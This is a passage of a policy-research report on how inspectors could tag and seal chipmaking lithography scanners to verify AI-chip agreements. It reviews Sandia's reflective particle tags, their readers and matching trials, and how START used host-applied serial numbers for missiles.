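# Inspector-applied tags and seals for identifying chipmaking tools

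## What an inspector's tag must prove about a chipmaking tool

Tags and seals are small devices that inspectors fix to equipment so they can later recognise a particular item and see whether anyone has opened or removed it. Nuclear inspectors have relied on them for decades. More recently, AI governance researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit the production of AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large AI systems. Such an agreement may need a reliable count of lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. An inspector who returns to a chip plant after a year and finds a lithography machine where last year's record puts one has to decide whether it is the same machine. Nobody appears to have published a trial of a tag or seal on a lithography machine, so most conclusions about using them there are inferences from other equipment.

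*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could use the number of lithography machines in a plant to put an upper bound on its output. This would help them check a limit on the number of chips, which *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists among the rules that plant inspections might check. The bound depends on an accurate count, so it fails if the host (the state or company that owns and runs the machines) can show inspectors the same machine twice or swap a good machine for a poor one between visits.

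### The machines and their serial numbers

Chipmakers build a chip in layers. For each layer, they coat a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film, expose a pattern in the film, and then etch or fill the areas that the pattern leaves open. A scanner exposes the pattern with ultraviolet light. It projects a shrunken image of a mask onto one small field of the wafer while the mask and wafer move in sync, then moves to the next field. A modern scanner processes more than a hundred wafers an hour. The most advanced scanners use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) names the Dutch company ASML as their only maker. An electron-beam system draws the pattern directly, without a mask, by steering one or more focused beams of electrons across the film. This gives very fine detail but takes far longer, so the industry uses such systems mainly to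 make masks, and laboratories use them for research and small runs.

Both kinds of machine normally leave the factory with a serial number on a metal plate. If an outside company built the machine, the number is useful because the supplier keeps its own records of what it sold and to whom. An inspectorate (the body that applies and checks the tags) could compare the plate with those records. Without them, the number is only a claim by the host.

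A host that builds its own scanners can number them as it likes, or not at all. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, was trying out a deep-ultraviolet scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen which included former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, partly with parts from older ASML machines. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. If a host builds one machine from two old scanners, or two from one, nobody outside can say which plate belongs on the result. Even on a machine that arrived whole, the host controls the plate, the number stored in the control software and the plant's maintenance records, so all three can match and still be false.

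Even so, serial numbers have a respectable record in arms control. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that a few US-Soviet and US-Russian treaties used them to help detect the diversion of missiles (under START the host supplied the numbers), and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses them to track reactor fuel assemblies. For AI chips, however, Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, "Basic serial numbers are not adversarially robust." They are considering a state willing to spend billions of dollars to get around an agreement. They suggest instead identifying each chip by a secret cryptographic key, or by a physical unclonable function, a circuit whose random manufacturing variations give it a response that is very hard to copy. Neither method seems to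 work for a home-built scanner, because the host would have built the electronics that hold the key.

### Tags, seals and an unbroken record

A tag is a feature, attached or natural, that identifies one particular item through a number or pattern that no other item has. Baker adds that the feature must be hard to counterfeit, or at least hard to counterfeit quickly. How long counterfeiting must take depends on the time between inspectors' visits, because a host with a year to work on a copy is a much greater threat than one with an afternoon.

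Some tags are added to the item, such as a patch of resin with mineral flakes scattered through it. An intrinsic tag is a feature of the item's own material, such as the fine texture of a metal casting. In both cases the inspectorate takes a reference reading at the start, and inspectors compare every later reading with it.

A seal is a device that shows whether somebody has opened a closure or joint. Anyone with cutters can get through most seals, but the cutting leaves evidence, so seals are usually described as "tamper-indicating". Each seal also needs a unique identifier, or the host could cut it and fit a new one of the same model. Wasil and colleagues describe IAEA seals as having such identifiers as well as showing interference. On a scanner, a tag on the frame would identify the frame, while a seal across the joint between frame and lens would show whether anyone has had the chance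 to change the lens.

Inspectors want all this to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that an item is the one inspected before. Baker's account of the IAEA's containers and cameras explains that if the devices show nobody got at the nuclear material during some period, the inventory from the start of the period still holds at the end. A single gap in the record invalidates that inference. An inspector who finds the seal on a scanner cut can't be certain what is behind it and has to establish the machine's identity again another way.

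### Three ways to falsify a count

Suppose an agreement allows a country ten scanners, five at each of two plants, and the inspectorate has tagged them 1 to 10. The host secretly builds an eleventh at the second plant. If it can counterfeit a tag, it fits the new machine with a copy of the tag on scanner 3, which is at the first plant, and notifies the inspectorate that scanner 3 has moved to the second. Inspectors visit the second plant and read six tags that appear genuine. The host then reports that scanner 3 has moved back, and some weeks later inspectors read five tags at the first plant. Their list still has ten numbers, although the country has eleven scanners. The trick fails if inspectors visit both plants on the same day, because they read tag 3 twice, but a small inspectorate cannot do that often.

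A host can deceive inspectors by moving a genuine tag to another machine, without having to copy it. Suppose the host takes tag 3 off a modern scanner, glues it to a worn-out machine that was due for scrap, and moves the modern scanner to an undeclared building. The tag still passes every authenticity test because it is genuine. Inspectors count ten scanners as before, but only nine of them can print advanced chips, and the tenth modern scanner is running unmonitored in the undeclared building. To guard against this, the tag has to be attached so that it visibly breaks when someone removes it.

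Damage or replacement that inspectors fail to notice or interpret is harder to guard against, because it can also have innocent causes. If a cleaning solvent clouds tag 3 so that its pattern no longer matches the reference reading, the inspector can either raise an alarm over what may be an accident or attach a new tag to the machine. If the host has already swapped the machine, the new tag makes the substitute legitimate. The inspector's list still has ten current numbers, but it no longer includes one of the original scanners. The host can also leave the tag alone and replace the parts behind it. It moves the lens and the moving stages from scanner 3 into a new frame elsewhere, then fills the old frame with substitutes. Tag 3 still matches its reference reading and the inspector counts ten machines, but there are now eleven. Only a seal on the joints or a second tag on the important parts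 would reveal this, and ordinary servicing also opens those joints.

One missing scanner matters far more than one missing chip, so random sampling, which could work for chips, is little help with scanners. Baker assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. Even in a world with 2.5 billion such chips, he calculates, inspectors would have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a violation if they checked a random 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year. In a country with 200 tagged scanners, an inspector would have to read 180 tags to have the same chance of reaching the one that the host has tampered with. In practice inspectors would read all 200, so even a low rate of false alarms would be a problem. If one reading in a hundred wrongly failed, each round would start two disputes on average.

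### What a good tag leaves open

A tag that survives all this establishes that the machine in the bay is the one the inspectorate tagged. It does not show where the machine was before the first reading. It also does not show what the machine has printed since, because a scanner can run day and night or stand idle under the same tag. For output, Baker turns to instruments on the production line, checks on a plant's purchases of materials, and permanent monitoring of what leaves through the gates.

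A tag also cannot prove that no untagged machine exists elsewhere. Baker recounts how the IAEA's earlier nuclear verification system, which concentrated on facilities that states had declared, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. His measures against hidden chipmaking machines therefore rely little on tags. Inspectors would search declared plants, check their floor plans for secret rooms, and follow the sales of equipment suppliers. Satellites would look for new plants, and challenge inspections (visits to nearly any location, whether declared or not) would settle suspicions.

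Tags do make that search more useful. Without them, finding a scanner in an unexpected place doesn't prove a violation. The host can say that it is one of the ten permitted scanners and was recently moved, and the inspectorate would have to count all the others at once to refute that. If every permitted scanner carries a tag, a single untagged scanner is enough to prove a violation.

### Chipmaking machines in the proposed AI agreements

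Of those who have proposed AI agreements, Baker comes closest to asking for such a scheme. In an appendix he sketches a hypothetical agreement, which he is careful not to recommend. Each state would tell an international organisation the location, specifications and unique identifier of each of its advanced AI chips. It would report the same details for "the machines that make them" and keep it all up to date. The agreement includes a separate duty to ensure that each chip has an identifier, but no equivalent duty for the machines. Baker assumes that the machines will have identifiers and leaves open who applies them and how. Since the state does the reporting, it would presumably submit its own serial numbers, with all their weaknesses.

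He also warns that inspecting chipmaking machines directly could be harder and more disruptive than inspecting chips, and could raise stronger worries about secrets. He means checking that the machines build the required features into each chip, which goes deeper than reading a tag. Still, an inspector who needs to reach a tag behind a scanner's covers would probably hear the same objections.

Scher and Thiergart propose that firms register key production facilities and document the transfer of components along the supply chain. Intelligence agencies and an international body would track the major items, including EUV machines. Scher and Thiergart rate this tracking as moderately feasible within one to three years and leave the details to future work.

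The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes into much more detail, at least about chips. Within 120 days each party would submit a register of its larger chip clusters, including "serial or other unique identifiers where available", and would update it at least every 90 days. Lithography machines fall under the draft's definition of chip manufacturing equipment. Nobody could sell or transfer them unless the agreement's technical body authorised and tracked the move, and even a transfer between parties would need the consensus of an executive council that at first consists of the United States and China. Yet the article on chip production has no rule for identifying an individual machine, and it leaves monitoring methods to a future annex. This is an odd gap, because tracking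 a transfer requires somebody at the receiving plant to confirm that the crates contain the machine that left the sender. The draft also treats broken chips as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction, but it has no such rule for an individual scrapped scanner, to which a host could attach a stolen tag.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in July 2026. Seven included a registry of chip locations, three included inspections of chip plants and two included export controls on chipmaking equipment. Their comparison has no category for registering or tagging the machines. They grouped similar measures together, so a detail in one of the proposals could have been lost, but the idea does seems to have received little attention. They do not think tracking the equipment is urgent, because they judge that plants able to make frontier AI chips are too large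 and complex to build in secret today. They think tracking would become more useful as the amount of computing power needed for a violation falls. Their judgement depends partly on the small number of suppliers, and domestically built scanners would weaken it.

None of these proposals settles who would apply a machine's identifier. If the host applies it, the inspectorate receives the number from the party it is checking. If the inspectorate applies it, its staff have to work on the machine with their own materials, in a cleanroom whose owner worries about contamination and espionage. They also have to confirm, when they first tag the machine, that it is the one the host declared.

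## The reflective particle tag

The reflective particle tag is a small patch of clear resin, full of mineral flakes, that an inspector paints directly onto an item. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed it so that inspectors could recognise individual missiles under arms control treaties. The flakes lie at random and have flat, shiny faces. When a lamp shines on the tag, only the few faces at the right angle reflect its light into the camera, so a photograph shows bright points on a dark background. If the lamp moves, other faces light up and the pattern changes. A set of photographs, each lit by a lamp in a different position, therefore records where the flakes lie and how they tilt.

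Sandia's published tests are good evidence that a reader can tell one such tag from another. It is much less clear whether the reader would detect that someone had replaced part of a tag, which a host might have to do to move the tag to another scanner.

### Why the pattern is random

*Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components* (Tolk, 1992) sets out four principles about copying that explain the design. They come from Don Bauder, who began this work at Sandia in the late 1970s. Bauder held that anyone can duplicate a pattern made to a specified design by using the same technology, as counterfeiters in Hong Kong had recently shown with the holograms on credit cards. He also held that a counterfeiter can copy any surface feature, at least down to the finest detail that an inspector could practically check in the field, and that the same goes for any two-dimensional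 pattern, however complicated. He concluded that the hardest pattern to copy is a multidimensional one produced by a random process.

Resin with flakes stirred into it fits that description. A counterfeiter could photograph a genuine tag and print the picture in metallic ink. The print may look right under one lamp, but under the next it shows the same bright spots, while a genuine tag shows a new set. To pass under every lamp, the counterfeiter has to fix thousands of flakes in clear resin, each in the right place and at the right angle. There is no mould or drawing to steal, and even the inspector who mixed the tag couldn't reproduce it.

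"Most difficult" is weaker than "impossible", but Tolk adds that nobody had demonstrated a practical way to copy a properly designed tag. He helped develop the tag, and the qualifier "properly designed" matters because the first version did not withstand attack, as the next section describes. A year later, in *Random Patterns and Biometrics for Counterfeit Deterrence* (1993), Tolk recalled one application in which the adversary might have spent over a million dollars on a single counterfeit. A modern scanner costs far more than that, so a host hiding one would have reason to spend at least as much on a counterfeit tag.

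An inspector can check a hologram at a glance but can't check a random pattern by eye, so the inspectorate needs a reader and has to store a reference reading for every tag. Tolk considered this the main drawback of the method. In the treaty version, each tag's data took up over 250 kilobytes. That is trivial to store today, but the inspector still has to bring the reader into the plant.

### Mixing and applying a tag

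The flakes are specular hematite, a shiny form of iron oxide. Tolk explains that Sandia chose crushed crystal because its irregularly shaped pieces give the inspector more to check and the counterfeiter more to reproduce. Aluminised Mylar, a metal-coated plastic film, would be adequate against a less determined adversary, but its pieces tend to settle at less random angles.

Published flake sizes differ. *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication* (Merkle, Horak and colleagues, 2010) gives a mean diameter of 177 micrometres for flakes ground from new ore from the original deposit to match the historical supply. *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags* (Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues, 2014) gives about 80 micrometres. Neither paper explains the difference, which affects how hard a tag is to copy because the same weight of hematite contains roughly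 ten times as many flakes at the smaller size. A later Sandia patent, *Non-contact rapid reader system for reflective particle tags* (Smartt, Sweatt and colleagues, 2020), gives 20 to 200 micrometres as the preferred width of the reflecting faces, so the design evidently tolerates a wide range.

The historical recipe is 28 parts resin to 72 parts hematite by weight. Hematite is nearly five times as dense as water, so the flakes fill only about a third of the volume and leave clear resin for the light to pass through.

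Tolk calls the adhesive one of the most difficult ingredients to choose. It has to be thick enough to hold the flakes in place while it sets, and stable enough afterwards that none of them shifts. It also has to grip the surface so firmly that the tag breaks into small pieces when someone tries to peel it off. This guards against transfer because the adhesive holds the flakes in their pattern. If a host scrapes the tag off scanner 3, the flakes in the fragments will no longer be positioned as they were in the reference reading.

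The historical resin was an equal mix of two commercial products that harden under ultraviolet light. According to Merkle and colleagues, it never hardens completely, because the flakes shade the resin beneath them. A compact battery-powered lamp hardens a tag within a few minutes. Merkle and colleagues also tried a two-part epoxy, which comes in a single-use pack with the flakes already mixed in and sets in about five minutes without a lamp. The epoxy is simpler to use in the field, but Sandia had put the ultraviolet-cured resin through extensive testing and security evaluation. Merkle and colleagues accept that a replacement would need its own full assessment.

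In their tests, Merkle and colleagues lightly abraded the surface and wiped it with propyl alcohol before applying a tag. Each tag also needs marks that let an inspector return the reader to the same position. On the prototype, these marks sat under clear resin, and a laptop displayed lines for the operator to align with them. For field use, they planned to put the marks among the flakes for security. They also built a frame with a cover to surround the tag. The frame's pin holes are arranged asymmetrically, so the reader fits only one way round. The inspector takes the reference reading once the resin is hard. A clear overcoat is optional and mainly protects against moisture and scratches.

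Tolk advises designers who want the highest level of security to plan for the tag while designing the equipment that will carry it. It is too late to do this for scanners already in service, so an inspector would have to use whatever surfaces are available.

### How firmly the tag holds

Merkle and colleagues also measured how well both resins stick to different surfaces. For the ultraviolet-cured resin, they pulled an embedded plunger out of a thin layer of tag material on seven surfaces, including stainless steel, aluminium, circuit board and painted metal. The historical recipe was the weakest of the mixes at room temperature, but also the most consistent. It failed at no more than about 2.5 pounds per square inch (17 kilopascals) on every surface.

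That sounds very weak for something that should stay on a machine for years, but Merkle and colleagues attribute most of the variation to the cured material itself, so the test probably measured how easily the tag breaks apart as much as how well it sticks. Breaking apart easily is not a drawback if the inspectorate is worried that someone will move the tag intact.

They gave the epoxy a more conventional test, in which a machine pulled apart a metal plug and a disc held together by the tag material. The results were a hundred to a thousand times higher than in the plunger test, but the methods differ too much for a direct comparison. The samples usually broke inside the tag material while the bond to the surface held, which is how a tag should fail. The exception was painted steel at −50 °C, where the paint came away from the steel.

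No chip plant is that cold, so the same failure might never happen by accident. But a host could deliberately loosen the paint with a solvent or a thin blade and lift the tag and paint off in one piece. If the host then glued that piece to another machine and painted around it, the tag would still match its reference reading. Merkle and colleagues did not test this attack. The risk suggests that an inspector should tag bare metal where possible, and at least examine the edges of any tag on paint.

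### From photographs to a verdict

Sandia's first readers included instant-print cameras, whose prints an inspector could compare by eye with those from an earlier visit. Tolk found that experienced operators matched these prints very reliably by looking for "constellations", but they could not always see whether a constellation had moved slightly between prints, as it might in a careful counterfeit. The treaty readers therefore used video cameras and a computer. The program removed the background from the new image, lined it up with the old one and subtracted one from the other. It then measured how much light remained, and a small amount meant a match.

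The pattern of reflections changes significantly if the reader is more than about a millimetre from its position at the last reading. Later readers therefore dock onto the frame around the tag, which also shuts out the room's light. Smartt and colleagues describe a docked reader with lamps at four angles and beams so narrow that a flake contributes to the image only if it lies within about one degree of the ideal tilt. Much of the tag's security comes from this narrow tolerance, because a counterfeiter who sets a flake at slightly the wrong angle loses its reflection.

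No two readings of a genuine tag agree exactly, because the camera moves a little and the tag wears. *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (National Research Council, 1993), which considered random patterns for US banknotes, describes the usual remedy. Developers take many pairs of readings from the same tag and many from different tags, calculate how closely the two readings in each pair agree, and set a threshold between the two groups of results. For arms control, they aimed for fewer than one error in a million in the field, counting both genuine tags that fail and wrong tags that pass.

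Bauder had also worked out a comparison that wear hardly affects. It divides each image into a grid of *n* cells, of which a share *p* is bright, and lays the new image over the old one. If both images show the same tag and are aligned, about *np* bright cells coincide; if they are misaligned, only about *np*² do, by chance. The ratio of the two counts is 1/*p*, so when one cell in ten is bright, aligning the images makes ten times as many bright cells coincide. If damage destroys a share *k* of the bright cells, both counts shrink by a factor of 1 − *k*, and the ratio is still 1/*p* on average, although it varies more between readings.

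This is valuable because a tag on a working machine will get scratched. But a comparison that tolerates accidental damage also tolerates deliberate damage. In Tolk's procedure, inspectors would therefore run the program and also look at the tag through a hand-held microscope to check that the flakes had the right size, shape and material, that the reflections came from them, and that there was no sign of tampering or transfer.

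### The matching program of 2009

In 2009 Sandia tried newer methods from computer vision. *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication* (Gonzales, Wang and colleagues, 2009) describes a program that compares a reference image with a new image taken under the same lamp. The program first finds distinctive spots in each image. It raises a brightness threshold through all 256 levels and groups neighbouring pixels that are no brighter than the threshold. If a group stays nearly the same size over many levels, it has a sharp edge, and the program should be able to find it again in another photograph. The program then runs through the levels in the opposite direction to find bright spots as well as dark ones. It found 12,215 spots in one tag image.

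The program then describes each feature in a way that stays the same if the camera turns or moves closer. It rescales the area around the feature to a square of 16 by 16 pixels, finds the main direction in which brightness changes, and turns the square so that this direction always points the same way. It then divides the square into 16 blocks and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions within each block, which gives a list of 128 numbers. The program pairs the features whose lists are most alike, and keeps a pair only if the best match is at least 20 per cent better than the second best.

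Some of the thousands of features will look alike by chance, so the program checks whether the matched pairs are geometrically consistent. It picks three pairs at random and calculates the transformation (a combination of shift, rotation and scaling) that maps the three features in one image onto their matches in the other. Then it counts how many of the remaining pairs this transformation aligns to within one pixel. It repeats this many times with new random picks and keeps the transformation that aligns the most pairs. The match percentage is the number of those aligned pairs as a share of all the features in the new image.

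Finally, the program rejects any match that requires a shift of 100 pixels or more, a rotation of 2 degrees or more, or a change of scale of 2 per cent or more, because a properly aligned reader should produce almost the same view each time.

Gonzales and colleagues had 4,932 images of 244 tags under four lamps. They compared one image of each tag, under a lamp chosen at random, with the whole collection. In 1,005 comparisons, both images showed the same tag under the same lamp. These true matches scored 45.47 per cent on average and 3.28 per cent at worst. False matches averaged 0.02 per cent and never exceeded 0.46 per cent, so any threshold between 0.46 and 3.28 per cent would have sorted every pair correctly. Even without a threshold, the program's limits on shift, rotation and scale accepted all 1,005 true matches and rejected every false one.

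The number of comparisons is slightly uncertain, but this makes no practical difference to the result. Gonzales and colleagues state 1,203,408, which is 244 times 4,932, but the rows of their table add up to 1,193,302. That is exactly the total if the program compared each of 242 images with the 4,931 others, so two tags may have dropped out.

The low scores among the true matches came from out-of-focus images, which better cameras should reduce. The same tag under a different lamp looked as unlike the reference image as a different tag did, and a statistical test could not separate the two groups. This supports Bauder's reasoning, because a flat copy that imitated the tag under one lamp would not help a forger under another.

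### What a match leaves unchecked

These figures show that nobody is likely to confuse two tags by accident. The figures are weaker evidence that the tags resist fraud, because Gonzales and colleagues describe no counterfeit or tampered tags in their collection. They also state that the program cannot detect tampering with small areas of a tag.

The areas may not even have to be small. A genuine tag in good focus scores about 45 per cent. If a host replaced nine-tenths of it with new resin and flakes and kept the last tenth in its proper place, the score should fall to roughly 4.5 per cent, which is still above the lowest score for a genuine tag. This estimate is based only on averages, and an inspector who looked at the tag would probably see the joint. But it shows that a threshold of this kind could accept a tag that is mostly new material. A host that had broken a tag while removing it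 could set one good fragment in fresh material on another machine, and the program might accept it.

Gonzales and colleagues planned to close this gap by lining up the two images, subtracting them and searching the difference for patches that looked too regular to be chance. Their design included this step, but they had not yet built or tested it. A year later Merkle and colleagues were still developing ways to assess incidental damage. They wanted a program that could distinguish a scratch or dent on an intact tag from a cut or a missing piece. An inspectorate would need such a program before it could rely on the tag.

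As another safeguard, Tolk suggested removing some tags at random and examining them in the inspectorate's own laboratory. He expected the threat of this to deter most adversaries. But removing a tag destroys it, so on a scanner the inspector would have to apply a new one during the same visit and be sure of the machine's identity while it had no tag.

### The trials of 2010

To test whether an ordinary operator could use the system, Merkle and colleagues built a prototype with a digital camera, two lamps and a laptop. They took 1,543 readings of three tags, removing the camera and repositioning it by eye each time. The system completed a reading in 86 per cent of the trials, with no failures caused by misalignment, and every completed reading validated the tag.

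The other 14 per cent, about 216 trials, failed because of the software. In nearly three-quarters of these, the software could not read the tag's printed label, and in most of the rest it failed to capture an image. Merkle and colleagues proposed replacing the label with a barcode, and the tags Smartt and colleagues used in 2014 carry a strip with a binary code across the middle. In a plant, failures like these would delay the inspection but wouldn't start a dispute, because the inspector could take another reading.

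False alarms are more serious. The trials produced none in about 1,327 completed readings. If those readings were independent, the true rate would very probably be below one in 440, and a country with 200 tagged scanners could expect at most about one false alarm every two rounds of inspection. However, the readings came from only three tags, so they are weak evidence of how much tags differ. Nothing suggests that these tags had spent years on a working machine. The trials tested only genuine tags, so they did not measure how often a fake would pass.

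### Reading a tag without touching it

A docked reader has to touch the frame around the tag, and the machine's owner may not allow that. In *Passive Optical Tag for Complex Geometric Applications with Non-Contact Reader* (2013), Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues mention cases where the host applies and reads a seal while the inspector watches, because the host does not want anyone else to touch the item. They add that a non-contact reader can be easier to certify for use. The frame is also flat, which rules out curved surfaces. All these problems could arise with a lithography scanner.

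A hand-held reader cannot be aligned as precisely as a docked one, because a person's hand moves. In *Development of a Non-contact Reader System for Reflective Particle Tags* (2013), Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues describe an early design that dealt with this by taking 126 photographs in about a second, at seven focal depths and in three colours of light from six directions. They also considered stirring a few large fluorescent particles into the resin as alignment marks.

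Smartt and colleagues built a simpler reader in 2014. It was a ring with handles, a camera in the centre and three lamps, and the operator held it about 10 centimetres from the tag. A computer compared the live picture with the reference and showed the operator two crosshairs and a kind of spirit level. When these lined up closely enough, the camera took about 100 frames in quick succession, and the software kept the best four for each lamp.

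They tested it on two tags. They compared features much as the 2009 program did and counted a tag as verified if at least 5 per cent matched, a threshold they say they set "arbitrarily". All 24 comparisons of a tag with its own reference passed, with scores from 7.93 to 35.62 per cent. Images of different tags had almost no features in common, and images of the same tag under the wrong lamp scored below 1 per cent. The gap between passing and failing scores is clear, but under one lamp three of the four images of one tag scored below 10 per cent, which leaves little margin for scratches or a less steady hand. In *Status of Non-Contact Handheld Imager for Reflective Particle Tags* (2014), Smartt had listed the effect of human motion on alignment and image quality among the things still to be tested.

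To tolerate that motion, the reader uses wider beams and a wider camera aperture, and so it also tolerates flakes that a counterfeiter has set at slightly wrong angles. Smartt and colleagues compared the two readers for tags with 80-micrometre flakes:

| | Docked reader | Hand-held reader |
|---|---|---|
| Lamps | 4 | 3 |
| Camera resolution | 1.3 megapixels | 4 megapixels |
| Tolerance for a flake's tilt | ±1.7° | ±6° |
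| Tolerance for a flake's position | ±6.7 µm | ±3.4 µm |
| Points that describe a flake's outline | 16 | 25 |

The wider beams also light up about 12 times as many flakes in each image. Smartt and colleagues combined these differences in a rough index of how unique a tag's image is. A tilt tolerance 3.5 times looser in each of two directions lowers the index by a factor of about 12, and the additional flakes offset this. The finer detail in outline and position then makes the hand-held reader's index three times as high as the other reader's. On this estimate, reading the tag without contact makes tilt measurements less precise but does not reduce security overall.

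The index deserves some caution because it treats every flake's outline and position as something the reader checks. The software in the 2014 test counted matching features and accepted a tag when one in twenty matched, so a counterfeiter would not need to get every outline right. Smartt and colleagues call the comparison very rough, and say that no formal method gives an absolute value for security because so much depends on how hard the tag is to replicate, which nobody tried to do for this test. An inspectorate with the host's permission to dock would do better to dock, at least until someone has tested the hand-held reader against deliberate copies.

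Sandia National Laboratories has since patented an easier way to align the camera. *Augmented reality for reflective particle tag alignment* (2024) covers a smartphone or tablet app that recognises the marks on the tag and draws two virtual sights on the screen. When the inspector lines up the sights, the camera is at the same position and angle as in the reference reading, and it doesn't have to touch the machine. The lamps must also return to their original angles, so a phone would presumably need an attachment to hold them.

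## The missile tags developed for START and the serial numbers the treaty used

Sandia designed the reflective particle tag for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991. The treaty limited long-range nuclear weapons, including missiles that the Soviet Union could move by road and rail. US laboratories spent six years on tags for these missiles and had two designs ready for use, but the treaty relied instead on serial numbers that each side put on its own missiles.

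The United States offered to give up its own proposal for high-security tags as part of a deal on monitoring missile factories, which would give it an independent count. The offer therefore does not show that states will refuse such tags. A country that builds its own scanners may have no factory exit where inspectors could make such a count, and serial numbers would then be much weaker evidence.

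### The argument from one untagged missile

Earlier treaties relied on satellites to count missile silos, bombers and submarines, which are much harder to hide than mobile missiles. In *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (1989), Fetter and Garwin proposed using tags to check a limit on mobile missiles. They started from the fact that a complete ban is easier to check than a limit, because a single sighting of a banned weapon proves a violation.

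To verify a limit on missiles, inspectors have to count them, but counting helps little unless they visit every site at once. In one example, inspectors find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December. The country could have 120 missiles that stayed put, or 50 that were moved between sites. Simultaneous inspections would give the total, but they would need many inspectors and would reveal where every missile was, which could invite a surprise attack.

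Fetter and Garwin suggested issuing one tag for each missile the treaty allowed. This turns the limit into a ban on untagged missiles. As with scanners, a single missile without a valid tag is evidence of a violation, so inspectors don't have to count them all.

Inspectors still have to find that missile. Suppose a country hides 100 untagged missiles in a deployment area, and each inspection covers 1 per cent of the area with a 20 per cent chance of spotting any missile there. Each inspection then has a 0.2 per cent chance of finding a particular missile and about an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 100. Fetter and Garwin calculate that four inspections a year would have an 80 per cent chance of exposing the violation within two years, however many legal missiles there were. If the country hid only one missile, the same eight inspections would have a 1.6 per cent chance of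 finding it. A single hidden scanner would be similarly hard to find unless inspectors had intelligence on where to look.

The host also controls access to the site. A host with an untagged missile in plain view would delay or refuse the inspection, so Fetter and Garwin thought inspectors would probably never find one during a visit. They would have to rely on the refusal itself, on signs of tampering, or on satellite pictures of missiles leaving the site just before the inspectors arrived. Tags could even make such evidence less persuasive, because other countries might come to accept only an untagged missile as proof.

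The more dependable benefit is that the host cannot keep hidden missiles with legal ones. It needs separate depots, repair crews and test sites for them, which cost money and involve more people who could reveal the missiles. This argument may apply even more strongly to scanners. A missile can stay in storage until a war starts, but a scanner is useful only while it is printing, which requires a cleanroom, wafers, engineers, and the machines that coat and etch. If inspectors can enter the declared plants, a host that wants to use an untagged scanner has to build much of a second plant around it.

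### Six years of work and two finalists

By 1989 the US government was paying for such tags. In *US START TID Development Program*, Fuller (2006) puts the cost at about $30 million over six years. He managed the work from 1990 to 1992 at the Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories. The department had hired Sandia in the mid-1980s to develop a tag for first-stage motors, the rocket motors that lift missiles off the ground. In 1988 or 1989 another laboratory defeated the first version of the reflective particle tag in a test.

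That defeat led to a larger programme, and Fuller suspects that embarrassment helped it get funding. An advisory group from seven laboratories concluded early on that no commercial device was secure enough. For each new design, the group picked one laboratory to develop it and another to attack it. For example, Lawrence Livermore attacked Sandia's improved reflective particle tag, and Argonne attacked an ultrasonic tag from Pacific Northwest.

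The developers assumed that the cheater would be highly skilled and have an unlimited budget, and that no inspectors would be permanently on site. They also assumed that both sides would know exactly how each tag worked, so its security could not depend on a hidden feature. A tag had to resist copying and be impossible to remove without damaging the missile. The same assumptions are reasonable for a scanner, since the host would be alone with the tag between visits and could watch the inspectors apply and read it. Policymakers also judged each system as if inspectors with no scientific training would have to use it.

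Most of the designs were inadequate. Several that read random surface features were not durable enough for the conditions a missile meets, a weakness that might matter less in a cleanroom. Another relied on the electrical behaviour of tangled metal such as steel wool, and did not reliably produce the same reading twice. The two finalists were the improved reflective particle tag and the ultrasonic intrinsic tag, which identifies a missile from the material of its casing. The Defense Department had copies of both systems made and began training the inspection agency to use them.

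Fuller's account is good evidence that independent testers need to attack a tag before anyone relies on it. It is weaker evidence of how secure the finalists were, because the government classified much of the work, especially the successful attacks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how hard the testers tried or what a successful forgery would have cost. Fuller also admits that the larger programme began with few formal criteria and that the laboratories put informal numbers on tamper resistance only later.

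### The numbers in Annex 6

The treaty's rules are in the State Department's *Annex 6 Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, which defines a unique identifier as a non-repeating alphanumeric production number, or a copy of it, that the inspected country applies "using its own technology". Fuller sums this up as "host supplied, host applied". The rule covered only intercontinental missiles for mobile launchers.

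Many of these missiles are kept in a launch canister, a closed tube also used for storage and transport. Fetter and Garwin had warned that if inspectors tag a canister without sealing it, the host could replace the legal missile with an undeclared one, which could then enter legal depots undetected. They mentioned a mesh of optical fibre that could wrap the canister and record any break, while still allowing small repairs.

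Annex 6 dealt with the problem through declarations. For a missile that left the factory after the treaty was signed, the host had to number both the canister and the first stage inside it, and declare which numbers went together. Neither number could change afterwards. Suppose the host declares that canister 50 holds first stage 12, and inspectors at a missile base read 50 on the canister. When the host takes the missile out years later to destroy it, inspectors read the number on the first stage, which should be 12.

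Inspectors could read the inner number only at that point, unless it was visible without opening the canister. A match would still prove little, because a host that deliberately swapped the missiles could have put 12 on the substitute. The rule was better at exposing careless records or a hurried swap. For missiles that already existed at signature, the host had to number only the canister, so the record did not identify the missile inside, and inspectors had to trust the host or rely on other checks.

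If inspectors could not see a number, the host had to copy it onto a visible part of the surface, and the host's escort chose where the inspectors stood to read it. Nothing had to be opened, but because the host wrote both numbers, the copy was not independent evidence of the item's identity.

A similar pair of numbers on a scanner, one on the outer covers and one on the frame or lens, would be cheap. The pair might also work somewhat better than on a missile, because engineers open a scanner for servicing and an inspector could ask to be present. The host would still supply the numbers, so they could support an inspector's tag or seal but not replace it.

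### Why the negotiators gave up the tags

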